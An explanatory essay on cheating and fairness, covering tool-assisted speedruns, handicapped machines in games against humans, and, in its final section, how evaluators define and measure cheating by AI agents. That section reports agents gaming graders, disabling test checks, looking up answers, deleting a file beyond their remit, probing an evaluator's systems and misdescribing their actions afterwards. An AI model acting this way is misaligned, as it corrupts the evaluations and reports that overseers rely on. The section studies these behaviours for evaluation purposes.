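A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible. People who make tool-assisted speedruns advance the game one frame at a time instead of playing in real time. They choose which buttons to press on each frame and return to a saved position whenever they make a mistake. The result is a file of button presses, which can come 30 times a second. TASVideos, a site that publishes these runs, compares the file to the paper roll of a player piano.

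A tool-assisted run uses far more precision than Snap Tap could provide, but hardly anyone in speedrunning minds, because these runs compete only with one another. Speed Demos Archive, which collects runs by unaided humans, considers it clearly cheating to use these tools against someone who doesn't have them. But it adds that a tool-assisted video is meant to show what could be possible in the game, not how skilfully somebody plays. *Definition of "tool assisted"*, a post on speedrun.com, gives a practical test based on what its author takes to be the consensus. A run is tool-assisted if nobody could do it with the physical console, the original game and the controller that came with them.

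People can also cheat in the tool-assisted category, for example by modifying the game or editing the video so that the run looks shorter. TASVideos requires the file of button presses, so it can play the run back on an unmodified game, where a run that relied on a modification won't work. The category accepts unlimited precision because its makers are looking for the fastest inputs that the real game will accept. Altering the game would defeat that purpose.

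An older TASVideos page, the *Hoax ’n cheat FAQ*, concedes that the site's members arguably cheat the games, because the programmers assumed that players would have human limits. It denies that they cheat the audience, which can find out how they made the runs. The site begins its reply with "Legitimate for what?" when it addresses whether the runs are legitimate.

### The declared class

In chess and Counter-Strike, organisers decide which skill they want to rank, then define a class of competitor by what help its members may use. Entrants declare, usually just by signing up, that they belong to that class. Using a machine's precision is cheating only if the class excludes it. Someone who knowingly makes a false declaration also deceives the other players, while someone in Madsen's position only breaks a rule.

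On this principle, "no human could do that" is never enough to support a charge of cheating, because the accuser also has to show that the player entered as an unaided human. The rival philosophical accounts of cheating could fit this principle, since they differ mainly on whether the rulebook, custom or the purpose of the game defines the class of entrant.

The principle doesn't clearly settle whether the professionals who used Snap Tap before August 2024 cheated. They had entered as human players using keyboards, and Valve had not specified how much of the work a keyboard could do. Calling them cheats seems harsh, but Valve could still conclude that their advantage didn't belong in the game and prohibit it in later matches.

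### A program that nobody mentions

Suppose a company wants to know how strong its game-playing program is. It enters the program on a ladder, a ranking that players climb by beating one another. The ladder's published description mentions only human players. The program's operator has agreed to the test, and so has the game's publisher, which writes the ladder's rules. The publisher supplies an ordinary-looking account, and nobody tells the opponents that they are playing a program.

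When a publisher privately lets a program play on its ladder under an account that falsely presents it as a person, the publisher and the operator are deceiving the other players together. The program may not be breaking a rule, since whoever makes a rule can usually make an exception to it. But its opponents joined the ladder that the publisher described, and a private exception doesn't change what they agreed to.

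Chess officials treat false identity as a problem of its own. FIDE lists it as a form of cheating, alongside match fixing. ICCF lets its members use engines freely, but it still wants to know whom it is ranking, so it suspends anyone who runs a second account under a clearly different name, whether manually or automatically.

The deception would remain if the program played as slowly and clumsily as a person. Its opponents would have less to complain about, but they would still be in an experiment they hadn't agreed to join. If the program also had superhuman control, they would lose ranking points to an advantage that the ladder's description gave them no reason to expect.

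The company does have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because people who know they are playing a machine may play differently, for instance by probing for weaknesses that no human would have, which would change the test's result. In 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously without deceiving its opponents, who had opted in knowing that they might face a program on the ladder. Similarly, patients can join a drug trial without knowing whether they will get the drug or a placebo.

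Players who don't opt in can still be affected, because a ladder ranks players against one another. When the program beats somebody, the players just below that person may move up. A few dozen games would barely disturb a large ladder, and the publisher could avoid even that by leaving those games out of the rankings. Still, this case shows that the principle has to specify who hears the declaration, because telling the organiser isn't enough if the people whose results depend on the class don't know about it.

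### Does being open about an advantage make it fair?

One could object that openness removes the deception but leaves the advantage. A Counter-Strike player who announced before every match that he was using Snap Tap would deceive nobody, but he would still stop more reliably than an opponent with an ordinary keyboard. If a declaration were all that mattered, people could use any help they admitted to. TASVideos is open to this objection because it defines cheating as gaining an unfair advantage by deceiving others. This definition wrongly implies that the player who announces his Snap Tap isn't cheating, even after Valve's ban.

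A player who announces that they use Snap Tap is still competing in the same ranking as people without it, rather than in a class that permits it. Tool-assisted speedrunners label their runs to prevent deception and keep them out of the human rankings to prevent an unfair advantage. Where everyone has to stay in one ranking, the organiser can give the same help to everybody, as Valve did with jump-throws, or to nobody, as it tried to do with Snap Tap.

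The objection still has some force when an organiser defines a class badly. If a publisher openly admitted programs of any speed to its only ladder, the programs wouldn't be cheating, but many people would face opponents they had no chance of beating and could fairly blame the publisher. Which classes a publisher should create depends on what it wants to rank and whether players have an alternative, and the principle of the declared class doesn't cover that choice. Correspondence players who dislike engines, for example, can choose CCLA's "Traditional" games.

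Separate classes can't help in a match between a person and a program, because separating the two would cancel the match. The organisers have to decide how much of the program's speed and precision to allow.

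## Can limits on speed and sight make a match between human and machine fair?

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposes a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered the objection that the judge could set arithmetic problems and identify the machine by its accuracy. He replied that the machine could get some wrong on purpose. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* quotes his phrase "deliberately introduce mistakes" and suggests that he included an example in the paper. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to do an addition and gives an answer that is off by 100.

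Researchers have since given both handicaps, the pause and the deliberate error, to programs that play against people. Turing meant them to fool the judge, which is the aim of his game, but in matches researchers use them openly to remove an advantage that people object to.

No set of handicaps makes a match between human and machine fair in every respect. But handicaps can show whether the machine would still have won without a particular advantage, which is often what people arguing about a match want to know.

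### What each handicap removes

| Handicap | What it takes away | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction delay | Responding to an event sooner than a person could | Accuracy, and attention to everything at once |
| Cap on actions | Giving more commands than a person could | Accuracy, and the freedom to save actions for the decisive moment |
| Added aiming error | Hitting the target every time | Speed, and full knowledge of where the target is |
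| Camera or pixel input | A ready-made list of facts, including facts that aren't on the screen | Exact judgement of distance, and fast reactions to what is on the screen |
| Physical body | Instant and error-free movement | Sensors and processing that are faster than a person's |

Nearly every complaint about a handicapped machine concerns something in the last column. For example, AlphaStar's developers limited how many actions it could take, but it used them very precisely in fights.

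How much a handicap weakens the machine also depends on the game. In a fighting game, every attack has a startup, a fixed number of frames between when it begins and when it can hit. A defender can block it on sight only by reacting within that time. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting game for testing agents, lets researchers set an agent's reaction delay and work out from the delay and each attack's startup whether the agent can react to that attack always, sometimes or never. A slightly longer delay may therefore make no difference unless it exceeds the startup of an important attack, which the agent can then block only by guessing.

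A delay can also change how an agent plays. *FootsiesGym* compares agents trained with delays of 0 and 12. The agent without a delay did better against an opponent that pressed buttons at random, but its play was brittle. The delayed agent did worse against random play but almost always beat an opponent that did nothing. Neither opponent is a serious test, but the difference suggests that adding a delay may produce a different kind of player, not just a slower one.

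### Early experiments with delay and error

The best-documented experiments with slowed-down agents date from 2017 to 2019. Programs have improved greatly since then, so the results are outdated, but the experimental designs are still useful.

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a 2001 fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that read the players' positions from the game's memory and chose an action 30 times a second. It could react in about 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200. The researchers took it to two major tournaments and published some of its results against ten ranked professionals. It came out ahead of all ten, with 65 knockouts to their 36 in total. Another player found that if he crouched at the edge of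 the stage, the agent would not attack and would eventually fall off the other side. When the researchers delayed the agent by 6 to 10 frames, or 100 to 170 milliseconds, its performance dropped sharply.

The follow-up, *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018), shows why that drop doesn't quite prove that the agent had been winning on reflexes. It implements the delay as a queue. Each action the agent chooses goes to the back, and the game carries out the one at the front. With d actions in the queue and an agent that looks at every f-th frame, the reaction time is d × f frames, plus an average of (f − 1)/2 frames for the wait until the next look. For d = 6 and f = 2, the total is 12.5 frames, or about 208 milliseconds.

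Such an agent has to choose an action without knowing what the situation will be when the action takes effect. It can take the queued actions into account, but this multiplies the number of cases it has to learn by Aᵈ, where A is the number of possible actions and d is the number of actions in the queue. The 2017 agent had 54 possible actions, so a queue of six would multiply the number of cases by about 25 billion.

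People have the same problem, and their brains seem to deal with it by predicting. In an illusion called the flash-lag effect, we see a moving object slightly ahead of where it was when the light left it. The 2018 team gave its agent a similar ability, using a learned model that works forward through the queued actions and estimates the situation when the new action arrives. It then tested agents with and without the model against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK.

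| Actions in the queue | Approximate reaction time | Predictive model | Result against Professor Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 208 ms | No | 0 wins, 6 losses |
| 6 | 208 ms | Yes | 3 wins, 5 losses |
| 7 | 242 ms | Yes | 2 wins, 5 losses |

These are very few games, but the agent that predicted also clearly beat the others when the team trained delayed agents against one another. Two agents with identical reaction times can therefore differ a lot in strength, depending on how well they have learned to compensate for the delay. People have had all their lives to learn this, so a researcher who only adds 200 milliseconds to a finished program probably puts it at a disadvantage to a human with the same reaction time.

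DeepMind tried both approaches with agents that played Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III. Two teams try to steal each other's flags, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. The agents played from pixels, but they tagged far better than the 40 people in DeepMind's tournament. According to *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, and humans in 559. The agents landed 80% of their tags and the humans 48%.

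The researchers first handicapped the finished agents without retraining them. Cutting the agents' accuracy to about the human level made them win less often, but they still won more often than humans did. Slowing their average response to as much as 375 milliseconds had no effect on their win rate, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85% of their games. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the opponents in these tests were the game's own scripted bots at a middling level, and an agent far better than its opponent can lose a lot of its ability before it starts to lose games.

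The later test, by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) in *Capture the Flag*, was better. From the start of training, their agents saw everything 267 milliseconds late. When people then played against these agents, strong players won 21% of their games and intermediate players 12%. Even testers looking for weaknesses to exploit won only 30%. The delayed agents made about as many tags as the humans but did more with the flags, which is good evidence that they won through something besides quick reactions.

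The humans had some advantages too. The agents saw a picture of only 84 by 84 pixels, which may be why they made only 0.5% of their tags at long range, compared with 17% for humans. A handicap meant to bring a machine down to the human level can be unfair to the machine if it is already below that level in some other way.

Handicaps on precision make less sense when the contest mainly tests precision. Sony AI's program Gran Turismo Sophy reached superhuman control in the racing game Gran Turismo in 2022. Racing drivers also make decisions, such as when to overtake, but people admire them largely for how precisely they control a car at its limits. Adding steering errors until the program drove like a person would remove much of what the race was meant to compare. Delaying the program's reactions would be more informative, since drivers who know the track can plan for a corner well before they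 reach it.

### Drones with one camera

In drone racing, humans and machines fly the same kind of drone. Human pilots see the course through a camera on the drone and steer by remote control, while an autonomous drone has to work out where it is and steer itself. In 2022 a system called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races.

More recent work has focused on removing help from outside the drone. *On Your Own* (2025) reports tests in two kinds of arena. In an instrumented one, engineers could use exact measurements of the drone's flight to fine-tune how it estimated its position and controlled its movements. There it outperformed professional pilots. In an arena without the instruments, it was competitive with a champion. The champion may have been harder to beat than the other pilots, so the difference between these results does not show how much the instruments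 helped.

That drone also had two cameras, which make it easier to judge depth. Its developers planned to replace them with one, to bring it closer to a human pilot. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a drone that already races with a single camera and no external motion tracking. The drone won the autonomous contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and also beat human champions in knockout races there.

So autonomous drones no longer need instruments around the track or a second camera to beat very good pilots. Removing these aids doesn't restrict how quickly a drone can react or how steadily it can fly, though, and a race tests both. A pilot who lost to MonoRace could still say that it won by reacting faster, but would struggle to explain why that shouldn't count in a race.

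### A table-tennis robot with human reach

Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony AI, is an arm with eight joints, two of which slide it around the court. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* describes how Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) based its specifications on human players. They filmed two strong players with motion-capture equipment to decide how far the racket had to travel, and settled on an area of 3.6 by 3.6 metres. They also timed rallies between professionals, who hit the ball once every 1.01 seconds on average and once every 0.67 seconds at the fastest. Their target for the robot was a full swing every 0.8 seconds with the racket moving at 20 metres a second, about as fast as in an elite player's smash. The finished arm reached a racket speed of 22 metres a second.

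The rules needed some adjusting. A player normally tosses the ball with the free hand to serve, and Ace doesn't have one. The international rules let a referee make an exception for players who can't use both hands because of a disability, so the engineers built a mechanism for one-handed serves. For safety, the players also had to stay on their own side of the table instead of changing ends.

Ace has a human-like body but does not sense the game as a human does. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) lists nine ordinary cameras and three vision systems with sensors that respond only when something in view changes. Together they track the ball 200 times a second and also measure its spin. The whole system takes 20.2 milliseconds to respond, compared with about 230 for an elite player.

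Top players hit the ball an average of 0.66 seconds after their opponent does. After reacting, a human has about 0.43 seconds left to move and Ace has about 0.64. Some shots arrive in less than a quarter of a second. A person who waited to react to them would have almost no time to move, so people anticipate them instead.

Ace had to learn some anticipation too. As its training began to include professionals' shots, it had less time to respond, so the team rewarded it for moving into position early. The robot reacts much faster than a human player, but it also has to move a body with weight, so it shares part of the player's problem.

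In its first official matches, in April 2025, Ace won three of five against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, according to Robohub's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. It did much better after the team gave it stronger motors, lighter parts and a larger neural network. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports the results of nine sessions against professionals, each with one or more best-of-three matches.

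| Opponent | Date (2026) | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Matches Ace won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagao (woman) | 17 February | 195 | No | 100% |
| Shiomi (woman) | 26 February | 32 | No | 75% |
| Ono (man) | 4 March | 296 | No | 0% |
| Shiomi (woman) | 18 March | 32 | No | 100% |
| Okano (man) | 18 March | 179 | No | 100% |
| Kihara (woman) | 25 March | 13 | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 25 March | 99 | Yes | 33% |
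| Igarashi (man) | 25 March | 211 | Yes | 50% |
| Hirano (woman) | 21 April | 5 | Yes | 100% |

Ace beat seven of the eight players at least once. Mukai and colleagues report eight of nine, probably because they counted Shiomi twice. Five of the sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires, so the other four are better evidence. In those four, Ace won every match against the two women but lost at least half of its matches against the two men. Some games ended 11–10, so the matches evidently didn't follow the usual rule that a player must win by two points.

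Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, who might break through its defence with more power or better serves. She said it made no mistakes in a steady rally. She also missed being able to read her opponent's mood, since a robot doesn't get discouraged when it falls behind.

Ace's power doesn't explain these wins. Its rally shots were about as fast as the professionals', and it couldn't match their most extreme spin. Its serves were stronger, and from February 2026 they had more spin than the professionals'. According to *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (2026), Ace won between 51.5% and 58.7% of the points on its own serve in April 2026. Professionals typically win about 53% of theirs, so Ace's serve gave it only a modest advantage.

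That leaves consistency and fast reactions as likely reasons. Sony AI considered it particularly important to cut the time for detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. Playing some matches with the cameras' data delayed by 200 milliseconds would show how much the reactions matter. Peter Stone, the company's chief scientist, says the work has focused on physical skill and that tactics and strategy could improve. If so, Ace's wins are almost the opposite of what people hoped to see in StarCraft, where they wanted to know whether the machine could think better than a professional. But table tennis has always tested physical skill.

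### Musk's terms for League of Legends

In November 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI was developing the Grok models, proposed that Grok 5 play a top human team at League of Legends, a team battle game much like Dota 2. Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera and react and click no faster than a human. It isn't clear whether the match took place.

The terms deal with most of the complaints about AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. But "no faster than a human" needs a number, and a cap based on professionals' fastest bursts would have the same flaw as AlphaStar's. The terms also don't limit accuracy, so Grok could place every click perfectly. And a team of identical copies might coordinate better than five people can, as with OpenAI Five.

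Musk's proposal could have covered these points with a speed cap measured over a short window, an aiming error based on measurements of professional players, and a rule on how the copies may communicate. Even with those limits, someone could still object that Grok doesn't get tired.

### Where should the handicaps stop?

Critics of handicaps sometimes argue that there is always another advantage to remove. Once researchers have slowed the machine down, it still clicks too accurately. If they add errors, it still pays attention to the whole screen, and if they fix that, it stays calm when it is losing. By this argument, the handicaps would end only when the machine was equivalent to Canaan and colleagues' flesh-and-blood human. The Quake III team also thought that fair comparisons between people and machines in action games would probably remain very difficult.

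This objection is right about complete fairness, but organisers don't need it. As in human sports, they only need to deal with the differences that would spoil the contest they want to hold.

Researchers often have an aim other than a fair match. Firoiu and colleagues slowed down their Smash Bros. agent because they wanted to compare how well machines and people process information, and fast reactions got in the way. For that purpose, a handicap works like a control in an experiment. A researcher can vary a program's reaction time, keep everything else the same, and see how its results change. The program doesn't have to match people in every respect for this to work, so it doesn't matter that it never gets tired.

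The comparison with a drug trial has a weakness, because speed affects which plans are good, just as accuracy does in darts. A program trained with instant reactions will have learned plans that depend on them. Slowing it down removes those reactions and also makes its plans unsuitable, so the researcher has changed two things at once. Retraining it at the slower speed solves this problem, but the researcher is then testing a different program from the one that won the match.

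A handicap can help researchers study one of a machine's abilities without settling what the organisers owed the human player. If a professional agreed to play an opponent with roughly human abilities and lost, she may not care that the match isolated one of those abilities well.

### Measuring the win rate at several delays

It is hard to tell from a single match at one delay how much the delay mattered. Playing many games at several delays and comparing the results is a better test.

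Suppose two programs, A and B, play a fast duelling game against the same group of professionals. Without a delay, both programs react almost instantly, and each wins 76% of its games. Researchers then add delays of 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds. Each program plays 200 games at each setting, in random order, and the professionals know that the delay varies but not which delay they are facing. The researchers also train a new version of B for each delay. These numbers are all invented.

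| Added delay | Program A | Program B | Program B, retrained for each delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 100 ms | 77% | 68% | 74% |
| 200 ms | 74% | 45% | 72% |
| 300 ms | 73% | 22% | 66% |

Program A's curve is flat. With 200 games and a win rate near 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so the small differences in its column could easily be chance. At 300 milliseconds A reacts more slowly than most people and still wins nearly three games in four, so its fast reactions weren't the reason it won.

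The flat curve doesn't show that A makes better decisions than the professionals, because A may be winning by never missing or by watching the whole screen at once. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the test with increasing amounts of aiming error, and then with a restricted view. They should also check that the opponents are strong enough. If A won 99% of its games at every delay, the curve would also be flat, but mainly because the opponents were too weak.

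Program B's win rate falls steeply as its reactions slow. If the fall is a straight line between 100 and 200 milliseconds, the win rate reaches 50% at about 180. An average person needs about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, so at human speed the program would lose more games than it won. A professional who lost to it would have been right to say that its speed was essential to its success.

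The retrained versions win 72% of their games at 200 milliseconds, so the original's collapse doesn't show that B has poor judgement. The original relied on its fast reactions because it had them, and it learned another way to win when it was retrained without them. If the retrained versions had collapsed too, that would be much better evidence that B had few strengths besides speed. Even then, the researchers should check at which delay the win rate drops. A sudden fall between two delays may mean that one important attack has become too fast to block on sight, and that B, unlike the professionals, hasn't learned to guess when it is coming.

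The two columns for B address different complaints. One complaint is that the program in last month's match won only because it was fast. The results for the original test this, since the original played that match. The results for the retrained versions test the broader complaint that machines can beat people at this game only by being fast, which is wrong in this example.

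## What do evaluators of AI agents call cheating, and does intent matter?

Evaluators of AI agents usually say an agent cheated when it passed a task, or tried to, in a way the designers didn't mean to allow. The agent's intent doesn't affect whether its score is valid, but it does matter to anyone who wants to predict how the agent will behave in real work.

People watching AlphaStar's battles could see that something looked superhuman, but hardly anyone watches an agent take a benchmark. Evaluators have to search the transcripts afterwards, so they need to decide what counts as cheating. Two government bodies have published definitions, which agree on most cases but not all.

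### Two official definitions

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its definition of cheating in December 2025. According to Hamin and Edelman, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". The definition doesn't mention rules, so a model can cheat in this sense without disobeying anyone.

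The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own definition in July 2026. Under this definition, a model cheats when it does something outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden by the rules to reach its goal through a shortcut or workaround that the task was not meant to permit.

Under CAISI's definition, the agent that copied a published bug fix cheated, even though it had permission to search the web, because the test was supposed to show whether it could fix bugs. Under AISI's definition it probably didn't cheat, although someone could argue that copying was outside the scope of the task.

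The definitions can also differ in the other direction. Suppose an agent on a security task breaks into an off-limits computer, finds nothing useful there, and then solves the task properly. AISI would call the break-in cheating, but CAISI's definition doesn't cover it, because the agent earned its score by solving the task as intended.

The two bodies have different concerns. CAISI wants to know whether a score measures what it appears to measure. NIST's *Background* says that CAISI doesn't try to determine whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome. CAISI goes by the evaluator's intent, because a score that departs from it may not carry over to anything outside the test. CAISI also wants comparisons between models to be fair. If two models are equally good at fixing bugs, but one uses a loophole on the tasks it can't solve while the other gives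 up, the one that gives up scores lower even though it followed the instructions more closely.

AISI shares these worries, but it starts by asking whether people can trust a model to do what they intended. An agent that leaves its permitted area undermines that trust even if it gains nothing by doing so. AISI's security tests also involve instructing models to hack, but only within limits, so somebody has to say which targets are allowed.

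Both definitions can require an observer to know what the designers intended. CAISI's depends on what they meant to measure, which they may never have written down. Under AISI's, the observer can compare what the agent did with a list of rules, but no list covers everything an agent might try. To decide whether an unlisted act was "out of scope", the observer also has to ask what the designers had in mind.

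### Finding the answer and fooling the grader

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task, like a student who ticks every box on an exam because the marking machine will accept it.

CAISI found models looking up answers and exploiting the grading in its own tests. On Cybench, a set of security challenges where the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag, some models searched the web for the flags or for other people's walkthroughs. On SWE-bench Verified, some looked up later versions of the software, and others disabled checks that the tests relied on. On CVE-Bench, where the agent is supposed to exploit a particular known vulnerability in a server, some models crashed the server instead,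 and the grader counted this as a success.

Evaluators can reduce solution contamination by restricting what the agent can access. NIST reports that Scale AI, another company that tests models, caught some of them looking up benchmark answers. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. Blocking the web won't fix a grader that can't tell a crashed server from a successful attack, so evaluators also need to write better graders.

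The two categories also suggest different things about the model's usefulness. It is sensible for a programmer at work to look up a published fix, so an agent that does the same may still be useful in a job with web access, but hardly anyone would want one that disables the tests.

### How often evaluators have found cheating

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it used language models to review each one with a rubric. The rubric lists the known risks for that benchmark, gives examples of what to include and exclude, and has an "other" category for anything unexpected. NIST warns that spot checks may not be enough to catch rare cheating. For example, if 0.3% of transcripts contain cheating, a person who reads 100 at random has about a 74% chance of finding none.

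CAISI found that models solved the task by cheating in 0.3% of all Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, the share was 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming, and on CVE-Bench it was 4.8%. CAISI gives these as lower bounds because its reviewers may have missed some cases. The higher share on CVE-Bench is probably due more to the grader than to the models, because the same trick, crashing a server, could work on many of the tasks.

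AISI tested five models on its own security tasks, without prompting any of them to cheat. It too used a language model as a monitor, which read all of each run's reasoning and actions and flagged any cheating. The team revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on examples that people had already identified.

All five models tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives the counts for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%). The rates for Anthropic's models were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, each rate would have a standard error between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points. The difference between the highest and lowest rates would then be too large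 to be due to chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. Several runs on the same task are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its capability. But in a study that NIST mentions, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and more capable models generally cheated more. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can pass an impossible task only by finding a loophole, so models that are better at finding loopholes will pass more often.

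Impossible tasks also remove the need to judge whether a pass was honest. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes a related approach and plants loopholes in ordinary tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. Efroni's reason is that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable. The method gives a reliable count of how often models use the planted loopholes, but a model may still find one that nobody planted.

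The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

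Faisal also notes that the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, but the interval is 1.2% to 7.8%, so one shouldn't make much of small differences near the top of the ranking. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it sells private ones to AI developers.

### Why the figures aren't comparable

Cheating looks like a minor nuisance in CAISI's numbers but out of control at the bottom of Gray Swan's ranking, because the evaluators counted different things.

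| Evaluator | What it counted | Out of what | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Tasks that a model solved by cheating | All logs on one benchmark | 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat, successful or not | One model's runs on security tasks | 7.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model |
| Gray Swan | Runs in which the agent cheated | One model's runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |

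The same experiment could support a cheating rate of 15%, 33% or 37%, depending on what is counted. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 security tasks for the company Dreadnode. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of runs, but only 26.1% of runs were honest solutions. The remaining 15.4% were passes that involved cheating, which made up 37.1% of all passes. Kouremetis also gives a "cheat propensity" of 33.0%, which is higher than 15.4% presumably because it includes attempts that failed. CAISI's figures correspond to the 15%, and AISI's to the 33%.

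Even the 15.4% is about fifty times CAISI's rate on Cybench. Kouremetis concludes that earlier audits badly underestimated the problem, and he may be right, since CAISI called its figures lower bounds. But he also tested models from 2026, while CAISI searched its past evaluations in 2025. CAISI's logs may have included many models that were less able to find a shortcut or had less access to the web.

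The tasks also differ. AISI asks models to attack systems, which gives them the tools and some encouragement to attack the wrong ones. Gray Swan's scenarios resemble office work. In one that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan had built the scenario to test for this kind of behavior, and counts it as reward hacking because its measure includes crossing a boundary that the agent shouldn't cross. AISI would probably call it out of scope. CAISI's definition hardly fits, since the agent didn't exploit a flaw in the measurement.

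We therefore can't conclude from GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% in AISI's tests and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% in Gray Swan's that OpenAI's models have become more honest. They may have, but somebody would have to give both models the same test to show it.

A high rate of attempted cheating does not mean that published scores are inflated by the same amount. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. Cheating still creates extra work for reviewers and sometimes compromises the evaluation itself, as when it significantly affected the evaluator METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

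### What the models said when AISI asked

One simple way to detect cheating would be to ask the model. AISI tried this and found that models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, The Next Web took this to mean that most models "would not admit they had done anything wrong".

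That wording assumes that the models knew they had done something wrong. AISI is more cautious. It reports that models often acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, and says this may have been a genuine misunderstanding. If a model answers "no" when asked whether it cheated, that answer alone doesn't show whether it was hiding something or had a different view of what the rules permitted.

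A model's written reasoning is better evidence, when there is any. The models in AISI's tests often wrote nothing about the act that counted as cheating. Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for that step. But in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, and Mythos Preview recognising the rules but making exceptions for itself. Unclear instructions don't easily explain those runs.

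In another case, AISI had accidentally made one of its security tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and even ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

### Does it matter what the model intended?

Philosophers such as Green define cheating as requiring an intent to gain an advantage. Whether a language model has such intentions is a difficult question, but evaluators can make some progress without settling it. They can check whether the instructions forbade the act, whether the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning, and whether it stops once someone states the rule more clearly.

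Kouremetis tested the last of these. In one version of his prompt, he told models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the flag or solution. In a harsher version, he listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheat propensity fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the harshest version.

So about three quarters of the cheating disappeared when the rules became explicit. Much of it probably came from models that had treated a shortcut as permitted, or at least had no reason to think otherwise. But the harsher prompt also threatened a penalty, and models may have responded to the threat more than to the clarification. The remaining 8.5% is harder to excuse. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest prompt, and four cheated more with a stricter prompt. The cheating also shifted from searching the web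 toward probing the systems that ran the test.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a different reason to be careful about attributing motives. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

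Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied it even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

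If seeing one example can turn an agent that rarely cheats into one that usually does, a model's cheating rate depends on its surroundings as well as its character. A company that plans to run agents in teams can't learn much about them by testing single agents. Vaid's results also make misunderstanding a weaker excuse in some cases, since a "rejected" label makes it fairly clear that a solution is unwelcome.

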